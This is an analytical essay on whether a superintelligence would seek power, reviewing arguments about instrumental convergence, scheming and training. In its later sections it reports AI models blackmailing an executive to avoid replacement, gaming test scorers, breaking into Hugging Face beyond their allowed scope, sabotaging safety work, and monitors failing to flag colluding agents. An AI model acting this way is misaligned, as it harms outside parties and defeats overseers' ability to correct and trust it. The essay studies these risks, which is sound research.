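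A better reply from his critics is that Carlsmith's argument doesn't need the claim Thorstad asks them to prove, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek catastrophic amounts of power. It requires only that some deployed systems do, and that their combined efforts are enough to cause a catastrophe. If labs build thousands of systems, the danger could come from the exceptions even if the typical system obeys the law. The critics would still have to explain why training would produce such exceptions, and why the well-behaved systems wouldn't help to stop them.

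### Gallow's three biases

Gallow concedes more than Thorstad about where goals come from, accepting for the sake of argument that the desires of a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, amount to a random sample of all possible desires. He then uses decision theory to work out what Sia would probably choose. He proves that, for any two options, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. But when there are three or more options, some are more likely than others to be the best, and this leads to three biases.

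Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance. If an option could lead to many outcomes, its value is an average of theirs, and averages tend to fall in the middle. An option with one certain outcome is more likely to be the best or the worst available. Gallow doubts that this would make her seek technology or greater intelligence, since the results of both are hard to predict.

Sia also leans towards keeping her desires. In his example, she can keep them and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will certainly make her choose the first. Keeping her desires leaves two possible outcomes open instead of one. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the best choice two times out of three, by the same reasoning as in the stop-or-continue example.

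Her last bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered four different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. Waiting on the first day is best three times out of four. But this bias does not always favour survival, and Gallow gives a case where it makes her more likely to risk death. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of the possible plans involve playing at least once, so a Sia who picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it would be much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

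Gallow also stresses that the biases may be small. Someone choosing a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still be unlikely to do either.

The best reply came from a commenter in *Instrumental Convergence?*, who pointed out that comparing plans in pairs can hide what they have in common. In the stop-or-continue example, stopping has an even chance of beating any particular one of the other three states, but the best plan begins with continuing three times out of four. The commenter imagined an agent that makes a million small changes to the world. If it spends its first move improving its technology, every later change is ten times as large. Any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred, but nearly all of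 the best plans could still begin with the improvement. The number of available actions stays the same, so this would not be Gallow's bias towards more choices.

Gallow said of an earlier version of this example that he didn't know what randomly chosen desires would favour in it. The commenter seems right that a safe, general improvement that takes few resources would be attractive for most goals. It is much less certain that a superintelligence would often have such an opportunity, and the example still depends on the assumption that its goals are random.

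### When power is a predictable aim

Tarsney, replying partly to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, thinks they dismiss an element of truth. He considers agents that maximise expected utility, meaning they choose whatever gives the best outcome on average by their own measure. He assumes we know nothing about their final goals except that they don't value all outcomes equally. He proves that if one position lets such an agent do everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept a small risk to reach it.

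Real choices are rarely so clear, because gaining some abilities usually means giving up others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth.

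An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster should take the first position, where it can rule out the disaster, because the second would leave a one-in-six risk. But an agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, where it can get that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither position gives both agents more power, so predicting which one an agent will choose requires some knowledge of what it wants.

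Absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, removes this difficulty. No option is better than absolute power for an agent that maximises expected utility, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. So if a superintelligence had a good chance of gaining control of almost everything, its interest in power would be easier to predict. In a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up other things, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting its behaviour.

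Tarsney's agents have random goals, but real systems might predictably have values that make them dislike seeking power, or that make any power they gain good for people. Tarsney largely concedes this objection. His result therefore supports the claim that a system would be tempted to seek power if training had not made its goals safe, but it cannot show how common such systems would be.

### At whose expense?

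A system can seek power without taking any from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that if any one of them suggested a topping, the others would agree. Each friend therefore has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't give way. Even then, an agent may hold back. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which often seek power without destroying every rival, partly because they may care at least a little about the welfare of foreigners.

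Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a superintelligence that placed no value on people's welfare might prefer to trade with them. He imagines one that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc that people own. If people can punish theft severely enough, it does better to buy the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to whichever superintelligence takes the least from them. If it has no rivals, it still gains from leaving people enough to keep producing, like a ruler who taxes farmers without ruining them. And if it has no long-term interest in them, people can refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless it pays in advance.

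Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted machine that people can neither punish effectively nor escape. But his argument assumes that what people produce is worth having. A superintelligence with good enough robots might mine zinc more cheaply than any human could, and it might have a better use for the land and energy that people need. It would then lose little by ruining people. Thompson also presents the well-run tax regime as a way of avoiding catastrophe, but people would still be disempowered under it if they could never remove the ruler.

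### Would it succeed?

The chance of success also affects whether a system would try to take over. Suppose that an agent values complete control at 1 and a failed attempt at 0, and that cooperating with people would get it 0.6. It does best to attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 60%. If cooperation hardly served its goal and was worth perhaps 0.01, it would do best to make the attempt at any chance above 1%. An agent that is easy to satisfy is therefore much safer than one that wants as much as possible of something, even if neither cares about people. This calculation leaves out any scruples the agent might have about taking over, which would raise the threshold.

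*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, a system deciding whether to try faces a much more complicated choice. Good security and monitoring lower its chance of success, while every increase in its capabilities may raise it, so a lab that improves its models faster than its protections makes an attempt more attractive. But a system that could work this out might also see a reason to wait until its chances improved, so years without an attempt would not prove that it was harmless.

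## What goals would training give a superintelligence?

Developers train a language model by choosing the material it learns from and a way of scoring its output. An automatic procedure then makes many small changes to the numbers inside the model to raise its score. Any goals the model has result from those changes rather than being written in directly by a programmer, and nobody can yet read them reliably from the numbers. Optimists and pessimists about superintelligence mostly accept this description but disagree about which goals the procedure is likely to produce.

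### How a model gets its dispositions

A model first learns to predict text, in a stage developers call pre-training. It sees the start of a document, such as a news story or a forum argument, and training adjusts it to give a higher probability to the text that came next. Predicting human writing well takes some grasp of what people believe and want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) shows a version of Claude at this stage completing a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to keep track of David's ambition, but it did not need any ambition of its own, and it could have written characters with very different goals just as readily.

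Developers then train the model on examples of the behavior they want. Most are conversations in which an AI assistant answers a user helpfully and honestly, but refuses requests such as help with poisoning someone. The model learns to predict what this assistant would write, so in conversation it usually behaves like the assistant.

Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of training. The model attempts tasks and receives a score, or reward, for each attempt. The score may come from a person, another model or a program that checks the answer. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Since nobody has to show the model a good answer, it can find solutions its developers would not have thought of. It can also find ways of scoring well that they did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

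### Two goals with the same training record

Suppose a lab trains a model to write software and rewards it whenever its code passes a set of automatic tests. One task is to write a function that finds the middle value in a list of numbers. The tests check that the function returns 2 for the list (3, 1, 2) and 7 for the list (9, 7, 5). The model could write code that sorts the numbers and picks the one in the middle. It could also write code that recognises these two lists and returns the expected answers, but that code would be useless for any other list. Both programs pass, so both earn the same reward.

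One model might be disposed to write correct code and another to make tests pass. If the tests are thorough and the models can't see or change them, the surest way to pass is to write correct code, so both models do that. Their records could be identical after 10,000 such tasks, and the lab could not use them to tell which model it had built. The difference might appear only when a customer gave the model a job and permission to edit the tests.

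In practice, the two models' records would probably differ a little, and the difference could favour the model that aims at passing tests. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 tasks are very hard but have tests sloppy enough to cheat. The honest model solves 60 of them, while the other cheats and passes all 100. Training then pushes slightly towards cheating. The lab can fix only the sloppy tests it notices.

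### The comparison with evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that AI systems built with methods like today's would have preferences very different from human ones, and that once these systems were more powerful than people, they would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

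They support this with a comparison to human evolution. Natural selection resembles training in that it preserved the genes of whichever ancestors left the most surviving descendants. But very few people's main goal is to have as many descendants as possible. They want things like sweet food and sex, which tended to lead to descendants in their ancestors' environment. Once people were clever enough to change that environment, they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. In South Korea the average woman now has fewer than one child. Similarly, a superintelligence might want things that accompanied reward during training, and later find ways to get them that are of no use to people.

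In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith describes the fear that AIs will have strange, inhuman drives that "happen to lead to highly-rewarded behavior in training". He points out that the fear also assumes these drives would lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations. Strange drives wouldn't necessarily do that. For example, Thorstad's system that is slightly too enthusiastic about green tea would not threaten humanity.

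*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for relying on extended metaphor and offering no theory that data could refute. The comparison with evolution also has a weakness. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could hardly have made them want it. A language model has read more about honesty and kindness than any person could, so training can build on those concepts. Developers can also test a model in odd situations and retrain it if they dislike the result, whereas natural selection has no foresight. But the comparison does show that selecting for results can produce minds that want something else. The model that aims at passing tests is a non-biological example of the same problem.

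### Does it help to count the goals?

Some pessimists argue that training is likely to produce a schemer, a system that behaves well in training only to protect its chance of pursuing other goals later. Suppose a model wants to make as many paperclips as possible, understands that it is in training, and expects its developers to change its goals if it misbehaves. Its best plan is to behave exactly as they wish. Nearly any other long-term goal could give a model the same reason to behave perfectly in training, but only a few goals would lead it to do so without pretense. The counting argument is that, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer because there are so many more ways to be one.

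Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that AI systems never learn anything useful. They discuss a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers from 0 to 9999, and the number of ways to fill in the answers missing from the examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those ways are wrong nearly everywhere, so if training picked one at random, the network would have no realistic chance of learning to add. Yet such networks do get new sums right. To show that bad solutions are possible, they cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that got nearly all their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoided these networks, even though many of them were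 close to the one it found.

Counting arguments go wrong when they treat every possibility as equally likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle about the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The chance is 1/3 if the line joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if it crosses a radius at a right angle at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. So "random" has no definite meaning until the method of choosing the line is specified. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that most DNA sequences for a creature at least as clever as a mouse would produce one without legs. Evolution still produced many clever animals with legs, because legs are useful.

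Defenders of the counting argument answer that they never meant to treat all goals alike. They would give more weight to goals that training produces more easily, and they think most of the weight would still fall on goals people dislike. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader also pointed out that simple game-playing systems are far from able to scheme, and that even GPT-2, an early language model, could not deceive and plan ahead effectively. A network that only adds numbers cannot scheme either, since it does not know that it is in training and has no plans for afterwards. Its success shows that training favours simple patterns, but "pursue this goal and behave well until it is safe to stop" might also be a fairly simple pattern for a system that understands its situation. The same reader conceded that scheming takes extra computation, because a schemer has to keep track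 of both the truth and its pretence. Training might therefore favour honesty, though he thought the effect could be tiny.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has a goal stored inside it, separate from its habits of behaviour. They imagine a hospital planning system that generates many possible plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the search became very powerful, they expect the system would choose a silly plan that happens to score well, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. This is a good reason to doubt that every flawed objective leads to a clever plot. The example is less reassuring about how the system would treat people, because patients would still go without their operations.

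Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their argument doesn't justify such a low figure. They show that counting goals is a poor way to predict what training will produce, but refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. They do offer some evidence about what training favours. For example, it tends to produce functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing small signs that it could escape. But that tendency is far from proof that a much more capable system would never do so.

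In another experiment from the same discussion, Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a system to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. Developers can therefore sometimes correct a goal with a small change to the training, if they think of a situation in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. For a schemer, that situation is a real opportunity to take power. Developers cannot safely provide one, and a capable schemer might recognise a fake.

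### Characters learned from human text

Optimists think that pre-training gives developers a much better starting point than a random mind. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth thought it plausible, but gave only about a 10% chance, that AI systems would come to share human values without any special effort, because researchers kept improving ordinary methods. By late 2025, Garriga-Alonso was fairly convinced that something close to this was happening. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he argues that models learn what is good and bad from human text, and that further training easily pushes them towards the good. He had expected reinforcement learning to cause far more reward hacking than it did. He compares current models to the world's smartest 12-year-old, very nice and somewhat naive.

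Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, suggest why this might be so. They think a model learns in pre-training to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots from films. Later training selects one of them, which they call the Assistant, and refines it. Training the model to give a particular answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. People who talk to Claude are mostly dealing with this character, which has recognisably human traits because the model built it from human writing.

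This would explain some puzzling results. Models trained to write insecure code that nobody asked for can also start to express a wish to harm people, presumably because someone who sabotages software is more likely to be malicious in other ways. The same training does not have this effect if the instructions ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches cruelty, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting. Similarly, a lab that accidentally rewards the model for cheating on tests may teach it that it is a cheat, while a lab that says in advance that any way of passing is fine may teach it only to follow instructions.

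If this account is right, the orthogonality thesis remains true but is a poor guide to what labs will build. Training would start from the characters in human writing, and the dangerous ones would have familiar faults that researchers would know to look for, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. But plenty of those characters are bad, and many fictional AIs are very bad. When Anthropic's researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think the idea came from stories about AI, since nothing in the model's training would have rewarded an interest in paperclips. They want developers to add stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, so that the model has better characters to draw on.

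They are less sure that the character's goals are the only ones the model has. One extreme possibility is that the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop. Another is that the model has no more aims of its own than the laws of physics, and only the character plans. A milder worry, between these extremes, is that a model trained by a company to keep users talking might learn to switch between flattering, needy and provocative characters, depending on which one holds a user's attention. None of the characters would want to keep people talking, but the system as a whole would behave as if it did, so a good Assistant would not guarantee a good system.

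More reinforcement learning could make this worse. Game-playing systems have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by starting from random numbers and learning from no human games, so their skill at pursuing a goal cannot have come from any human character. Today's language models get much of their skill from pre-training, and Marks and colleagues think it is easier for training to adapt an existing character than to build a new kind of agent. They saw no sign that their account became less useful during 2025, when labs greatly increased the later stages of training, but they think it could become much less useful if that growth continues. Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* rejects the idea that doom is inevitable but warns against complacency.

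### Would good behaviour outlast human supervision?

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agrees with much of the optimists' description of current models. In the essay, adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, he says he would probably trust the considered values of one older model, Claude 3 Opus, over those of an average person. He is still very worried, because he thinks researchers have so far met only the easy version of the problem. When a person can read what a model did and tell whether it was wrong, developers can correct it and check that the correction worked. They lose this ability once a model does things too complex for them to understand.

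Jan Leike, who also works on the problem at Anthropic, shares this worry. He told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman yet. In his blog post *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that researchers rely on reading models' outputs for everything from making training data to measuring progress. Without that, he expects their work to feel like trying to raise a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust.

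Garriga-Alonso considers the objection that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to take over, and replies that they are also too weak to hide a plot. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and he says nobody has found plans for taking over the world there. He thinks some trace would have appeared by now if the models wanted to take over. This is reasonable evidence about the models of 2025, but Hubinger expects it to be less useful for later ones, since models are already getting better at recognising when they are in a test. Looking for plans in a model's written reasoning will stop working once models are good at hiding them.

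He also gives two reasons why their goals might get worse as well as harder to see. One concerns the characters that models play. A weak model imitates a real superintelligence badly, so reinforcement learning favours simpler characters, such as the AI systems of fiction. A much stronger model could play the superintelligence well, based on its guess about how a real one behaves, and would earn more reward by doing so. That character might be kind, or it might be ruthless and hide its intentions far better than a film villain does.

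His other reason, which worried him most, concerns training on long tasks. Companies would pay a great deal for an AI that could run a business for years. To train one, they would reward it for results that depend on gathering money and influence and staying in operation, the same means described in arguments about instrumental convergence. Such training might create an agent with long-term goals of its own instead of refining a character from human text. It would have a reason to behave well in training so that nobody changed its goals. If it did, its rewards would no longer depend on its real goals, which could stay wrong or drift further. Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that labs had not yet done much training of this kind but were clearly moving towards it.

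Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether good dispositions that a model learned while people could check them will last once people no longer can. Garriga-Alonso thinks each model can help supervise the next. If today's model is well disposed, it can examine a slightly cleverer successor more thoroughly than any person could, and that successor can do the same for the one after it. Hubinger also wants models to do much of the research on this problem. But he points out that people would first have to be able to trust the model doing it, and that labs racing each other might not leave enough time for that.

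Small errors can build up over a long series of such handovers. If each model had a 98% chance of passing on good dispositions intact, and failures were never repaired, those dispositions would have about a 67% chance of surviving 20 handovers. The real odds could be better, because a well-disposed model might find and correct faults that its predecessors missed. They could also be worse, because one schemer in the series could train its successors to serve its own goals and report that nothing was wrong.

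Nobody can observe those handovers in advance, so Hubinger proposes building models with known faults, such as a deliberately planted hidden goal, and checking which methods find and remove them. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on a goal that nobody knows about. Passing is more promising, but a superintelligence might hide its goals in ways that no researcher thought to plant.

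## What does the behaviour of present systems show?

No superintelligence exists to test, so evidence about how one might behave comes from the weaker systems that labs train now. Some of these have blackmailed fictional executives in experiments, and others have broken into a real company's servers. Labs also report that their newest models misbehave much less often than older ones. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from companies that sell the models and have more reason to publicise good results than bad ones.

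### Blackmail in an imaginary office

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, gave models from several developers a harmless business goal and control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it with another system and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan. Nobody had told them to do this, and they had no goal of hurting him. They used the threat to stay in operation, as the argument from instrumental convergence predicts.

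The researchers wrote the story so that the model had a motive, a damaging secret and few other ways to avoid replacement. These conditions rarely occur together in real offices. The experiment therefore shows that models can choose blackmail without being asked to, but gives little idea of how often they would do so in real workplaces.

The models that Lynch and colleagues tested acted against a company with legitimate interests. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) instead tests agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when a company's goals clash with ethical norms. Agents in these tests covered up fraud and violent crime for the company. The two faults may need opposite remedies, because making a model more loyal to its employer could reduce the risk of blackmail but make the model more willing to hide a crime.

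### Were the models only acting?

Language models learn from a lot of fiction, where a secret affair that comes up early usually matters later. A model that reads about an affair and its own replacement may just be continuing the story in the most predictable way.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) raises a broader doubt about such research. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't sell models, compare studies of scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some researchers took chimpanzees' combinations of hand signs for sentences. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of Nim, a chimpanzee he had taught to sign, he concluded that Nim was largely imitating his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked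 a strong theory, and they want researchers on scheming to avoid these mistakes. A transcript of a model plotting against its boss is only an anecdote unless the researchers also report how often this happens and whether it still happens when they change the scenario.

Some tests also leave it unclear what a good model should do. In a study by OpenAI and Apollo, a research organisation, two of the tests checked whether a model would report evidence of illegal activity to the authorities without telling its user. *I must delete the evidence* points out that the study doesn't specify the appropriate behaviour. A critic could call the model misaligned whether or not it reports the crime, since reporting it secretly deceives the user and staying silent may help to conceal it.

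A model that is only acting can still do harm if it has real tools, for example by sending a blackmail threat from a real email account. But whether it is acting does affect how we should expect it to behave in other situations. A model that resorts to blackmail because its situation resembles a thriller may behave well in the dull situations that make up most work, whereas one that does so because it wants to keep running could be dangerous wherever somebody plans to replace it.

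Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test, which counts against the idea that the models were only playing a role. But a model's statements about what it believes are weak evidence, and conduct that affects real people is more informative.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimated that about 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained private database records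 and code. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of what the agents were trying to do. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

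They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test would score them. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the flags without solving their tasks. But after reading a published paper about the test, they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags and fail any agent that had cheated. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool this scorer. OpenAI was not using such a check, and by METR's account, the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

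METR also had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. Of these, 97 showed interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, which was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. Many had several motives, with 66 interested in shared infrastructure or login credentials and 21 in helping other agents. None of the seven motives METR lists is a wish to harm Hugging Face or its users.

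The agents were therefore closer to indifferent than hostile, though they understood that they were breaking the rules. Many wrote that the attack went beyond their assigned task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher and ask for access to data, because that would be manipulative. But METR found that such concerns very rarely limited what the agents did. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None of the agents in the transcripts alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. On a much smaller scale, the agents resemble Häggström's Go-playing machine, which can work out that an act is wrong and still do it.

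The agents' conduct fits only part of the theory of instrumental convergence. As the theory predicts, they collected credentials and computing resources that could help with many tasks. But some also risked their own success, or ended their own runs early, to gather information for the others. An agent that put its own survival first would not have done this. One likely reason is that many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances. Most were also copies of the same model with similar tasks, so losing one run could still serve a shared aim. If copies of a superintelligence shared a goal, a threat to shut down one of them might do little to deter the rest.

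The cooperation also bears on Garriga-Alonso's hope that each model could help supervise the next. METR relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, because people could not have read them all in time. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident they would have detected any. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious.

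There are other reasons to be cautious about the findings on motive. The investigators did not have time to check the 100 classifications in detail. They inferred motives largely from what the agents wrote, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what drives its behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, although METR says that it withheld nothing important to the conclusions except what is marked in the text. METR took no payment but used free computing credits that it valued at roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions.

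Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about anecdotes has less force here, because the investigators had a large number of transcripts and counted what they found. Role-play may still be part of the explanation. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, switched off some safeguards for the test, and given many of them tasks they couldn't complete. One researcher also told METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. But even if the agents were playing hackers, they targeted a real company, and many of them had recognised that it was out of bounds. Anthropic has disclosed that four of its models broke into outside systems during tests, which suggests that the problem is not confined to one lab.

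Neither case took place in ordinary use, where people give models different tasks and other safeguards apply. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of how training produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Both matter a great deal for predicting how a superintelligence would behave. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate such questions after incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct.

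### Bad conduct that spreads

Experiments on training offer one possible explanation for misconduct that nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that narrow training on insecure code can make a model malicious more generally. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), describe the effect as broad but uneven, since the same model may answer one question harmfully and another normally.

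Zhang and colleagues investigated where this unevenness comes from. Before giving a model the narrow training, they recorded its internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading a question. These numbers helped predict how well or badly it would answer that question after the training. So the outcome seems to depend partly on what the model was like beforehand, not only on the bad examples. They also varied the schedule of the narrow training to see whether a model could learn the same task equally well and behave better elsewhere, but found no strong case of this.

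These researchers deliberately gave their models bad examples, which a careful lab would try to remove. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, concerns a fault that a lab could introduce by accident. The Anthropic team let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. The model then misbehaved in other ways, including by sabotaging work on AI safety. However, the team had made cheating more likely by giving the model information about how to cheat and choosing tasks where cheating would work.

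The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to cheat for a better score. Their conduct may have the same explanation, but nobody has published evidence that their training followed this path. The experiments still give labs a practical reason to fix even small cases of cheating.

### Newer models score better

The strongest evidence of improvement comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. The company's automated audit looks for bad conduct by putting a model through about 2,000 simulated scenarios. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Anthropic found the new model did better than its recent predecessors on nearly every measure. Attempts to exceed the limits set for the model fell by about 85% compared with Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude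 Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026). The remaining attempts were all of low severity, and the model reported them itself.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the company extended its tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. This makes the result more relevant to the Hugging Face attack, in which many agents started looking for ways to cheat after receiving impossible tasks. Two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, also tested the model before its release, but the audit results are Anthropic's own measurements of a product it was about to sell.

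An audit of 2,000 scenarios can't rule out rare failures. Suppose a model did nothing seriously harmful in any of them, and that they were a fair random sample of the situations it would face in use. At 95% confidence, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 0.15%, or 1,500 serious failures in a million tasks. The sample is also unlikely to be fair, because the scenarios are simulated and the model may notice.

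Other tests of Opus 5.5 were less encouraging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports how it behaved as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in normal use. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A model can therefore become better at staying within its instructions and still help people who give it malicious ones.

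Anthropic's overall risk rating did not improve along with its models' audit scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, described the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable model on general release, as very low and reported no new concerns about Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company said that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Three weeks later, it kept the rating at low for Opus 5.5 despite that model's record audit scores. These are the company's assessments of its own models, but it had no obvious commercial reason to give itself a worse rating, so the change is more credible than praise for its own product would be.

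A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. *Section 4a*, which summarises part of the system card for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling the model the best-aligned it had released "by a significant margin". Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If a new model misbehaves half as often, but each incident does ten times as much harm, the expected harm is five times greater.

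According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence that one of the most advanced models of 2026 still had problems obeying limits. It is also evidence that tests can find such problems before release, and that a lab will sometimes act on them at a commercial cost.

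### Can models repair one another?

Finding a fault is more reassuring if developers can also remove it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI systems could do this work. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's rules. Claude then proposed training methods and data to reduce each failure without making the model being trained less capable.

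According to Anthropic, Claude found fixes for all ten. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not used while developing them, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had worked with. For deception, Claude closed 85% of what the company calls the safety gap, while human researchers closed 20%. At least two of the three authors had ties to Anthropic, which would benefit commercially and scientifically if its models could do safety research.

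The results are good news about faults that people already know how to measure, but a superintelligence's most dangerous faults may not be among them. A scheming model, for example, could get a perfect score on a deception benchmark. Automated researchers can also cheat. Anthropic reported that some in another of its projects exploited the way they were scored, in ways their developers had not expected.

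*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a less visible danger. If developers train AI systems to do research that human reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those the reviewers are least likely to catch. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes because they share their training, so agreement among ten copies that a new system is safe may be little better evidence than one copy's assessment.

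### Evidence about a much more capable system

The harmful behaviour of present systems doesn't establish that a superintelligence would try to disempower humanity. The Hugging Face agents took more access than anyone had given them, but they did so to pass a test, which requires far less power than ruling the world. Thorstad's question about how much power a system would seek remains open. But the attack is evidence that a system can cause serious trouble without a grand or malicious goal. A more capable system that pursued its score with the same disregard for outsiders could do far more damage.

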